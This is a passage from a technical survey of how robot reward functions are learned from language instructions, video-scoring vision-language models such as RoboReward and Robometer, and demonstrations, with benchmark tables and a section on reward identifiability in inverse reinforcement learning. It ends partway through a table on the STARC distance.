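*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) trained a classifier on pairs of an instruction and a finished state. The method, AGILE, runs in a small grid world where an agent moves coloured blocks, and a typical instruction is to put a red circle above a blue square. The classifier $D(c,s)$ outputs the probability that state $s$ satisfies instruction $c$, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever this exceeds 0.5. As in VICE, the agent's own states serve as negative examples, so as the agent improves, more of its successes are labelled as failures and the reward becomes less accurate. AGILE handles this more crudely than positive-unlabelled learning does. It discards the highest-scoring 75% of the agent's states, which probably include the real successes, and uses only the rest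 as negatives. When the researchers discarded fewer, performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps.

The agent succeeded 99.5% of the time, close to the 99.9% of the best agent trained on the true reward. Bahdanau and colleagues held out a tenth of the 990 possible instructions, and the agent did just as well on these. But the held-out instructions contained no new words, only new combinations of familiar shapes, colours and relations. The method also needed a lot of data. With 8,000 pairs the agent succeeded 60% of the time, and the best results required more than 100,000. The classifier learned the meaning of each word from those pairs. For example, the researchers decided that "above" should mean directly above, and the classifier learned that sense from the examples, though a block in the top corner of the grid is arguably also "above" one in the bottom corner.

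Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, used demonstrations instead of finished states. Their 1,413 tasks, set in 76 simulated house layouts, each had a command of the form "go to X" or "move X to Y", and every training task had ten demonstrations. They fitted a single reward network to all the training tasks with the maximum-entropy model. The table shows the agent's success rate, in percent, when a planner with full knowledge of the house computed the best behaviour under each reward. The first row is a policy trained to copy the best actions directly, and the last is a reward network fitted to the true reward values, which would not be available in practice.

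| Method | Training tasks | New tasks in familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward fitted to the true values | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The learned reward carried over to new houses better than the policy did. For "go to the fruit bowl", a reward only has to recognise fruit bowls, whereas a policy needs a different route in every house. But the reward was hard to learn from. Without the planner, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent succeeded on only 8% of the tasks in new houses. Most of that failure was due to poor exploration, since the agent did hardly better, at 9%, with the reward fitted to the true values. When the researchers added a hint computed from full knowledge of the house, the agent reached 57.5% with that reward but only 14.9% with the learned one. Fu and colleagues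 suspect that the learned reward has small false bumps. These make no difference to a planner that takes the large reward at the goal into account, but an exploring agent may get stuck on them and never reach the goal. The learned reward was also often high when the agent carried an object to the right place but didn't put it down.

Both methods need examples of the task done well. LOReL, introduced by Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, avoids this need by having people describe whatever a robot happened to do. For a real arm at a desk, the researchers took 3,000 recorded episodes from another project, many of which completed no task, and had crowd workers write two descriptions of each, phrased as commands. LOReL trains a classifier that takes the first image of an episode, the current image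 and an instruction, and outputs the probability that the change between the images completes the instruction. Its negative examples are image pairs matched with an instruction from a different episode, and correct pairs in reverse order. Adding the reversed pairs raised the robot's successes at opening the left drawer from three in ten attempts to nine, and the right drawer from none to four, but did not change its success at reaching for an object.

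Nair and colleagues tested in a simulator how well LOReL handled new wording. The training data were 50,000 episodes of random movement, which a program labelled with 2,311 distinct instructions. On six tasks, the robot succeeded 56% of the time with the original wording, 51% with an unfamiliar verb or noun, and 46% when nine volunteers had rephrased the commands creatively, for example "spin nozzle left" for "turn faucet left". The robustness came from a language model, already trained on ordinary text, that encoded the instructions. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch, success fell from 40% to 21%. All six tasks were in the training data, so the experiment shows that the reward can handle new words for a known task but provides little evidence about new tasks.

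### Scoring how well an image fits a sentence

Since pretraining on text helped so much, a model pretrained on text and images together might need no robot data at all. The usual choice was CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021. It consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, that both output vectors of the same length. During training on captioned images, the vectors for an image and its own caption move closer together, and those for mismatched pairs move apart. To use CLIP as a reward, a designer encodes the instruction once as a vector $\mathbf{g}$, encodes each camera image as a vector $\mathbf{s}$, scales both to length 1, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

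$$R(s) = \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{s}$$

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this score alone. They also proposed a correction, because an image vector reflects the lighting and background as well as the task. The user writes a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, and CLIP turns it into a baseline vector $\mathbf{b}$. The corrected reward is

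$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac12\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\big\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ is the point closest to $\mathbf{s}$ on the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain cosine. At $\alpha = 1$ only the position along the line counts, and that depends on how much better the image fits the goal sentence than the baseline sentence.

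Suppose the baseline is "a cabinet with three drawers", the goal is "a cabinet with its middle drawer open", and the cosine between the two sentences is 0.8. A dim image of the open drawer has a cosine of 0.30 with the goal and 0.25 with the baseline. A bright image of the closed cabinet has a cosine of 0.32 with the goal and 0.34 with the baseline. Using the plain cosine with the goal as the reward wrongly ranks the closed cabinet higher. With $\alpha = 1$, the open drawer ranks higher, with a reward of 0.97 against 0.94. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the line between baseline and goal may miss something relevant to the task, and found that intermediate values of $\alpha$ mostly worked best.

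Their main experiment used a simulated humanoid and sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers watched 100 rollouts per task and counted a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. The agent succeeded in every rollout at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded at "hands on hips" in 64% of rollouts, and never succeeded at standing on one leg or crossing its arms. All these results used the plain cosine. The researchers tested the correction separately on kneeling, where it brought the scores closer to human labels of individual images, but they did not show that it produced a better policy.

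Agreement between CLIP's scores and the human labels rose gradually with the size of the CLIP model, but the trained agent's success at kneeling jumped from 0% with the three smaller models to 100% with the largest. Success also depended on how the simulation looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the agent knelt successfully 36% of the time. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute the failures with arms and hands to CLIP, which may not distinguish these poses from ordinary standing. Standing on one leg might be impossible because the simulated humanoid has round feet.

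At Google DeepMind, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned the same similarity into a yes-or-no reward by comparing the instruction with other instructions:

$$p(l \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}_l/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}_{l'}/\tau)}$$

Here $l$ is the instruction, the sum runs over $l$ and its alternatives, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when $p$ exceeds a threshold. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in cosine affect $p$. If an image has a cosine of 0.30 with "open the middle drawer" and 0.29 with "open the top drawer", a temperature of 0.01 makes the probability 73% for the middle drawer. If CLIP gives both instructions the same cosine, the probability is 50%.

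Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated phone. Larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, again gave more accurate rewards and better agents. The prompt "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures and rarely contain instructions. The learned reward stayed somewhat above the true one, but the true reward never fell while the learned one rose, so the researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget.

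A model trained on single images does not learn to measure progress. In *LIV*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) therefore combined CLIP's training with VIP's. They started from CLIP's weights and trained on 90,000 captioned clips of people working in kitchens. VIP's part of the loss arranges the frames of a clip by their distance from the last frame, and CLIP's part pulls the last frame towards the caption. An image should then move closer to the sentence as the task advances, and the reward for a step is the gain in similarity. They also proved that a version of VIP's loss with sentences as goals reduces to CLIP's loss if every clip is one frame repeated.

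Later tests on simulated robot arms were less encouraging. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran ten standard tasks, and an agent trained on the similarity score alone solved none of them, including opening a drawer. Asked to open a door, one such agent moved its gripper to where it would be once the door was open, without touching the handle. Adding LIV's score to the true success signal lowered average success from 37% to 28%.

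Researchers have since largely moved from raw similarity to models trained to judge robot videos, such as RoboReward and Robometer. CLIP scores, which take little compute, are still used as a supplement. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) adds a CLIP score to a hand-written reward and subtracts the image's similarity to the first frame, so that the robot is rewarded for changing the scene. On six short test episodes, the score rose between successive stages of a task in 13 of 18 cases. It was least reliable for small objects, such as a peg about seven pixels long in CLIP's input.

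### Rewards written as code

A language model can also turn the instruction into a program that computes the reward from the simulator's variables. Two systems from 2023 made this approach well known. In the summary by Zhang and colleagues, whose survey covers progress rewards, Text2Reward converts a task description into an executable reward function, and Eureka refines such functions using feedback from training. For the drawer, the process might go as follows:

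1. The language model receives the instruction and a list of the simulator's variables, and writes several candidate programs. One of them computes $r = -d + 5x$, where $d$ is the gripper's distance from the middle handle and $x$ is how far the middle drawer is open, both in metres.
2. An agent trains on each candidate for a while.
3. The training record goes back to the language model. It shows that under this candidate $d$ fell to 1 cm but $x$ stayed at 0, so the robot hovers at the handle without pulling.
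4. The language model revises the program, perhaps by adding a reward for gripping the handle, and training starts again.

A person can read and correct such a program, which is impossible with the weights of a neural network. But the loop needs a separate measure of success to determine whether a revision helped, and that measure is hard to write outside a simulator. The survey adds that a program can be precise and still misaligned with the intended behaviour when the available variables leave out part of the task. For example, a program that reads only $d$ and $x$ cannot penalise scratching the cabinet.

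The third step also depends on a short trial showing which candidate is best. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by copying a partly trained agent several times, training each copy briefly on a different reward, and scoring all the copies with the same measure of success. On a simulated cabinet task, the ranking was unreliable while the agent was weak. Early trials either produced no stable winner or favoured a reward that gave credit for rough progress, but a different reward won consistently later in training. An early comparison could therefore discard the program that would have worked best in the end.

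The best choice may therefore be to change rewards partway through training. With hand-designed rewards, agents trained throughout on the one closest to the task reached an average peak success score of 0.215 over eight runs, but fell to 0.022 by the end. Agents that first trained briefly on the rough-progress reward peaked at 0.389 and finished at 0.163. Doubling the warm-up removed most of the gain in the peak. With two sets of programs written by language models, the short warm-up raised the peak from 0.145 to 0.207 and from 0.211 to 0.639. However, Wu and colleagues found no schedule that was best for every set, and results varied widely between runs. Their procedure also compares programs only by the success of the agents they train. If the simulator's measure of success ignores scratches, a program that leads to scratching can still rank higher.

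### What "open the middle drawer" leaves out

Even a reward that fits the sentence perfectly can differ from the intended reward, because the sentence is incomplete. It does not specify which cabinet is meant if the room has two. The house tasks in *From Language to Goals* had this problem, since one house contained two beds and the agent could not ask which one the user meant. The sentence also does not specify how far the drawer should open. In the simulator, 54 mm is enough, but someone who wants to take out a saucepan needs more.

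The instruction also doesn't specify how carefully to pull. Adding "slowly" would not help with LOReL because it compares only two images, and Nair and colleagues give "close the drawer slowly" as an example of what it cannot capture. A CLIP score computed from single images has the same limitation. A program could penalise speed, but only if someone asked for that. The instruction doesn't specify a method either, so the robot could pull the handle, pry at the edge of the drawer or tip the whole cabinet forward until the drawer slides out. A demonstration would settle much of this because it shows a procedure as well as a result.

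Rocamonde and colleagues expect a greater risk of misspecification in tasks that are hard to describe in one sentence. They suggest using a model that can discuss the task with the user first. Such a model could ask which cabinet the user means. It would also have to ask about things the user has not thought of, such as a glass on top of the cabinet.

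## How do general-purpose robot reward models work, and how accurate are they?

A general-purpose robot reward model takes an instruction and a video of a robot, and scores how well the robot carried out the instruction. Ideally, it works for any robot and any task. Recent reward models build on a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network trained on images or video together with text. Unlike CLIP, a modern VLM can process several frames at once and answer questions about them.

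The simplest approach is to question an existing VLM without training it further. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. GVL shows a VLM the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks how far the task has advanced in each. Shuffling stops the VLM from simply giving every frame a higher number than the one before. TOPReward asks whether the video shows the task being completed, and bases the reward on the probability that the VLM answers "true". Zhang and colleagues caution in their survey that scores obtained without training often need rescaling or a threshold before they can serve as rewards.

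Training a vision-language model on robot videos with correct scores should make it better at judging robots. But most public robot recordings are demonstrations, so nearly all of them show success. A model trained only on successes could fit the data perfectly by giving every video full marks. Recordings of failures are scarcer and often unscored, so researchers create failure examples from recordings of successes.

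### RoboReward's five-point scale

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to score a whole rollout from 1 to 5. The table applies this scale to the instruction "open the middle drawer all the way".

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change | Only the top drawer is open |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change | The middle drawer has moved slightly |
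| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | The middle drawer is half open, and so is the top one |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet | The middle drawer is open almost all the way |
| 5 | Every requirement met | The middle drawer is fully open |

The scale measures only the final state, so a robot that knocks a glass off the cabinet on its way to the handle can still get a 5.

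Lee and colleagues chose five levels after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They trained VLMs to predict a yes-or-no success label, a continuous progress score or a five-level one, then trained policies using the predictions as rewards. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the true reward, while the learned yes-or-no label did much worse. They preferred the five-level score because people can apply it more consistently than a continuous one.

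### Turning successes into failures

Most of RoboReward's videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in the collection and gave each one a score of 5. They added RoboArena, a set of policy tests on one type of robot arm, which includes real failures that people had already scored. They created failures for the other robots by changing either the instruction or the video.

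Changing the instruction takes four automated steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes what happens in a successful video.
2. It plans new instructions that the same video would satisfy only to the level of a 1, 2, 3 or 4.
3. A smaller language model writes out one instruction for each score.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the results against the video and rejects inconsistent ones.

A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might be paired with a new instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, which earns partial credit, or to clean the pot, which earns none. The new instruction turns a success into a partial or complete failure. This is the reverse of hindsight experience replay, which changes the goal to turn failures into successes.

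The other technique keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. If a video stops when the gripper has just reached the drawer handle, it becomes an example of an unfinished task. GPT-5 mini checks these scores too.

The robot is competent in all these examples. A relabelled video shows it doing a different task well, and a clipped video shows the first part of a good attempt, so neither shows mistakes such as dropping a cup or missing the handle. Zhang and colleagues add that manufactured failures must look physically plausible, or they may introduce artefacts that a policy can exploit.

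### How accurate is RoboReward?

Lee and colleagues set aside 2,831 examples, each checked by a person, as the benchmark RoboRewardBench. It measures mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the correct one. This tests calibration, meaning whether the score itself is right. If each of the five scores were correct equally often, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The overall error is an average over 23 datasets, so a dataset with 19 examples counts as much as RoboArena, which has 1,000. The table shows 7 of the 22 models tested.

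| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (RoboReward 8B before training) | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B (RoboReward 4B before training) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its accuracy, because it helped to produce the labels. A manufactured example entered the benchmark only if its score passed a check by GPT-5 mini, and the person who then checked the example could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning. On RoboArena, where people gave the original scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B, although GPT-5 mini's overall error was 0.2 lower.

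Accuracy also varied between datasets. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks, but 1.394 on a dataset in which two arms handle a towel. On a third, where a robot sets a table or makes coffee, its error was 1.200, compared with 0.317 for GPT-5 mini. A low average error is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will judge a particular robot. *Robo2Process* (2026) also reports higher errors on RoboArena than the original results, with 0.996 instead of 0.768 for the 8B model and 1.089 instead of 0.806 for the 4B model. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which presents a newer reward model, shows a rollout that deserved a 1 but received a 4 from RoboReward 4B and a 5 from RoboReward 8B.

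When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model without the manufactured failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, which is worse than before any training on robot videos. Outside RoboArena, its training examples all had perfect scores, so it probably gave high scores to the other robots whatever they did. Leaving out only the clipped videos raised the error to 1.075.

However, the benchmark's failures outside RoboArena were manufactured with the same two techniques. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, the manufactured examples made almost no difference (the error was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without). The experiment therefore shows that manufactured examples help a model recognise other manufactured failures on many robots, but not that they help with real failures on those robots.

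### Training a real robot on the scores

A more practical test is whether a policy improves when it trains on the scores. Lee and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the reward model's training data, moving a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pulling out a drawer. They compared three sources of reward, starting from the same initial policy. The table gives the success rate over 20 trials.

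| Source of reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The gap between RoboReward and a person is 5 successes on the first task and 2 on the second, but its size is uncertain with only 20 trials. The improvement over the initial policy is much clearer.

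Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM that Google DeepMind trained on robot data, made errors that a person would easily catch. It gave a score of 5 to a rollout in which the gripper slumped beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but a 2 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave a 5 to a rollout that ended with the monkey hanging above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video of the shut drawer, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. They suggest that the model fills gaps in its perception with what usually happens in such a task.

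Lee and colleagues argue that lower error on held-out videos predicts better policies. In simulation, they found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it. But this figure comes from only three tasks. The reward models were also versions of a single model, from untrained to fully trained, so the correlation mainly shows that training the reward model helps. It is weaker evidence about how to choose between two well-trained models that make different kinds of mistakes. The real-robot results also support the claim, since RoboReward had the lower error and produced the better policies, but they compare only two reward models.

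### Robometer learns from comparisons

Suppose a robot carries a cup most of the way to a shelf and then drops it. It is hard to say what percentage of the task it has completed, but the rollout is clearly worse than one that puts the cup on the shelf. Liang and colleagues therefore trained Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model, to compare videos as well as score them. It receives an instruction and two videos, with eight frames from each so that it can't judge quality by length. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

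$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}$$

The progress loss applies to frames of the first video when their progress is known. In a successful recording, the target is the time label $t/T$. The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins, predicts a probability for each and learns to match the target. Its progress score is the probability-weighted average of the bin centres.

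The success loss trains a separate output to give the probability, at each frame, that the task is complete. Operators often keep filming after they finish a task, so Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each data source, noted when the task was done, and moved the end point accordingly.

The preference loss concerns both videos. If $P$ is the model's probability that the first video does the task better, then

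$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} = \begin{cases} -\log P & \text{if the first video is better} \\ -\log(1-P) & \text{if the second video is better} \end{cases}$$

This loss needs only the correct order, so the model can learn from a failed video that has no progress label.

Liang and colleagues make the pairs in three ways:

- **Different quality.** Both videos show attempts at the same task, but one got further. A failed attempt can go with a successful demonstration.
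- **Different tasks.** Each video shows a different task, and the instruction fits only one. The other gets a progress target of 0 throughout, however well the robot performs.
- **Video rewind.** Both versions come from one successful recording. One plays forwards, while the other plays some or all of the clip backwards.

For example, a forward clip might show the middle drawer open by 0, 15, 35 and 54 mm. The rewound version could continue with 35 and 15 mm, so the drawer appears to close and the clip's progress targets fall. This gives the model examples of a robot undoing its work, which demonstrations rarely contain. The technique comes from ReWiND, an earlier reward model. A closing drawer looks natural, but a rewound video of pouring would show water rising into the jug, so some of these clips show failures that a robot could not produce.

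The training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 videos paired with instructions, from people and 21 kinds of robot. For one humanoid-style robot, Liang and colleagues divided 34,098 long recordings into 216,911 of these videos, and they sometimes counted several camera views of one event separately. About 140,000 examples come from sources chosen for their mixture of good and bad attempts, but roughly 100,000 of those are simulated, so real failures are a small part of the data.

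### Frame order and ranking

Liang and colleagues used two measures that RoboRewardBench does not. The first, value-order correlation, is the correlation between each frame's predicted reward and its time in a successful video. A model could get a perfect 1 by using elapsed time as the reward, regardless of what the robot does.

The second, Kendall's $\tau_a$, tests ranking. It compares the final scores of failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task:

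$$\tau_a = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

With one attempt of each kind there are three pairs, so a model that orders two correctly and one incorrectly scores 0.33. A tie adds nothing to the numerator, which puts a model with only five possible scores at a disadvantage. Ranking also doesn't measure calibration, since a model that gives the three attempts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 ranks them perfectly.

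The table gives results on recordings that three institutions made for the test, which none of the models had trained on.

| Model | Frame order | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward, using Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND, trained on RBM-1M | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
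| Robometer, trained on RBM-1M | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The paper's text gives Robometer's ranking score as 0.66, but its tables list 0.64. The two RoboReward models show that a better-calibrated model can be worse at ranking. The 8B model had much lower error on RoboRewardBench than the 4B model but ranked attempts slightly less well. ReWiND was trained on the same million examples with a small network instead of the pretrained VLM, so its low score shows how much the VLM matters.

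Liang and colleagues trained three versions of Robometer and tested them on simulated tasks outside the training set. This controlled experiment shows that frame order is a poor guide to ranking.

| Training | Frame order | Ranking | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels, successful videos only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| The same videos, with comparisons added | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
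| Comparisons and failed videos added | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Training on comparisons as well as progress made the model worse at ordering frames but better at ranking. The version trained only on progress ordered frames almost perfectly, but its final scores for successes and failures differed by only 0.11 on average.

Liang and colleagues also removed each kind of pair in turn from the full training. The ranking score on the three institutions' recordings fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without video rewind, to 0.56 without different-task pairs, and to 0.59 without pairs of different quality. Unlike in the RoboReward experiment, training on manufactured failures improved judgments of real ones.

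### Robometer as a reward

Liang and colleagues ran a test on a real robot arm, which had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The initial policy succeeded in 20% of trials. After about 40 minutes of practice, success rose to 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward 4B. On a longer task, in which the arm put a toy corn cob in a pot and then added the lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

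Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to false positives. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm did something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object. Since the maximum score also ended the episode, the robot received credit for the mistake and lost the chance to correct it. Robometer has this problem too. Luo and colleagues found that training against either model increased both successes and wrong-object failures.

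The comparison also used RoboReward to score the robot during the attempt and decide when to stop, although Lee and colleagues had trained it only to score complete rollouts. Policy improvement is the measure closest to what a user wants, but Zhang and colleagues note that it also depends on exploration, policy design and how the scene is reset. A better policy therefore does not by itself prove that the reward is accurate.

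Robometer's accuracy also depends on the task. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) found it almost perfect at recognising success in one suite of simulated tasks, but weaker in two others, "Spatial" and "Long". Liang and colleagues warn that it may miss rare kinds of failure. It also can't sense force, so it may not detect an insecure grip until the object visibly slips.

### Newer models and current scores

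General-purpose VLMs have improved greatly since the RoboReward benchmark appeared in January 2026. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) tested several in October alongside Flora-Rewarder, a model NVIDIA trained to label robot videos. The table shows results on the two public benchmarks and an internal one. Its last column gives the share of failures each model found on the internal benchmark.

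| Model | Error on RoboRewardBench | Ranking | Frame order | Failure steps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 | 0.720 | 0.996 | 53.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | 0.823 | 0.997 | 0.0% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.470 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Robometer | 0.750 | 0.655 | 0.94 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 | 0.642 | 0.993 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 | 0.633 | 0.986 | 11.7% |
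| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 | 0.631 | 0.986 | 0.3% |

(Robometer's error is for a version trained only on RoboReward's data.)

GPT-6 Astra now beats both specialised models from early 2026 on every measure they share, without special training for the task. Flora-Rewarder has the lowest error, and Leng and colleagues say its advantage over Astra comes from partly completed tasks. For instance, when a robot toppled a bottle but didn't knock it off the table, Flora-Rewarder gave the correct score of 3, while Astra gave a 1.

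The newest models all score above 0.98 on frame order, so this test no longer separates them. The internal benchmark is harder. It divides 40 recordings of two-armed robots into half-second steps, which people labelled as normal, suboptimal or failed. Astra scored almost perfectly on frame order but identified none of the failed steps. This was partly because it underestimated how serious the errors were. It detected bad steps in general almost as well as Flora-Rewarder, and in one example it described a component falling but did not label this a failure. Flora-Rewarder also had the advantage of being trained on human labels for the quality of each action.

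Even so, Flora-Rewarder missed nearly half of the failed steps and labelled about 11% of the normal ones as failures. If one step in twenty were a failure and the rest were normal, it would raise about four false alarms for every failure it found. Its labels also draw on later frames, so Leng and colleagues intend them for recordings, not for rewarding a robot as it moves.

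## Can demonstrations reveal the intended goal?

Researchers can check a video-scoring model against human scores, but they cannot check a reward inferred from demonstrations this way, because nobody records the demonstrator's reward. If the demonstrator does what the designer wants, this hidden reward is the intended one, and an algorithm has to infer it from behaviour alone. Usually many rewards explain the same behaviour. In the earlier example with two drawers, adding 5 to both weights fitted the recordings just as well, and more recordings would not have helped. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when several candidates remain even with unlimited data. They add that this does no harm if all the candidates lead to the same result in the intended use.

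### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

The best-known such change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. The reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ then changes by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that the potential is 10 when the robot holds the drawer handle and 0 in every other state. The robot now earns an extra 9 when it takes the handle and loses 10 when it lets go. If it lets go one step later, discounting shrinks the loss to 9, so the two cancel. Never letting go gains nothing either, because the robot loses 1 on each further step, and these losses add up to 9 after discounting. The potentials cancel along every path, except for the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount,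 so the best policy stays the same.

When an action has several possible outcomes, redistribution over next states changes the reward for each outcome but keeps the action's average reward the same. Suppose a hard jerk on a sticky drawer leaves it fully open or half open with equal chance. One reward function gives 2 for fully open and 0 for half open, and another gives 1 for either. The jerk's average reward is 1 under both functions, so an agent that maximises its expected return will use it equally often under either.

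Outcomes that never occur don't affect the average, so redistribution can give them any reward. If the cabinet is bolted to the wall, for example, no demonstration can reveal how bad it would be to tip it over.

### What the standard behavioural models leave open

The amount of ambiguity that remains depends on the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three models that most algorithms use. They assume finitely many states and actions and unlimited data, so the ambiguity they find is not caused by a shortage of recordings.

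In the optimality model, the demonstrator only ever takes the best actions. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the demonstrator may take any action but takes better ones more often:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting perfectly afterwards. The demonstrator makes fewer mistakes when the parameter $\beta$, which Skalse and Abate call the temperature, is higher. The maximum causal entropy model is the version of the maximum-entropy model that correctly handles a partly random world. Its demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus for varied behaviour, and so avoids plans that a single mistake would ruin. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with connections they could miss.

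Under the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proved that these two changes, together with multiplying the reward by a positive number, are the only ones that keep all policies in the same order. So any reward that fits the behaviour perfectly ranks every policy as the demonstrator's own reward does. The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the behavioural model is right and the robot works in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations.

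Optimal behaviour reveals less about the reward. Someone who always opens the middle drawer shows that it is the best one, but not which drawer comes second. Rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 for the middle, top and bottom drawers fit the recordings, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and 0.8. Both give the same best policy, but a robot that cannot yet reliably open the middle drawer would try the top one under the first reward and the bottom one under the second. Even the full set of best policies can be identified only if the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the equally good actions. If the person always grips the handle from the left out of habit, the algorithm may infer that gripping it from the right is worse.

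### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Assessing how much harm the ambiguity can do requires a measure of how different two rewards are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain why subtracting one reward from the other is a poor measure. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 produces a large difference but doesn't change how it ranks policies. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for opening a drawer are almost equal, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

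They use a distance called STARC (short for standardised reward comparison), which takes three steps to compute:

1. Among all versions of each reward that differ only by potential shaping and redistribution, find the smallest, meaning the one whose squared values have the lowest sum. Call it $c(R)$.
2. Divide $c(R)$ by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

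$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac12\,\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert}\right\rVert$$

The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 when they rank them in exactly opposite orders. Suppose the robot repeatedly chooses, from the same state, whether to open the middle drawer, open the top drawer or do nothing. With only one state, potential shaping adds the same number to all three rewards, so the first step amounts to subtracting their average. If the intended rewards are (1, 0, 0), the distances are as follows.

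| Learned rewards for middle, top and nothing | STARC distance |
|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.2) | 0 |
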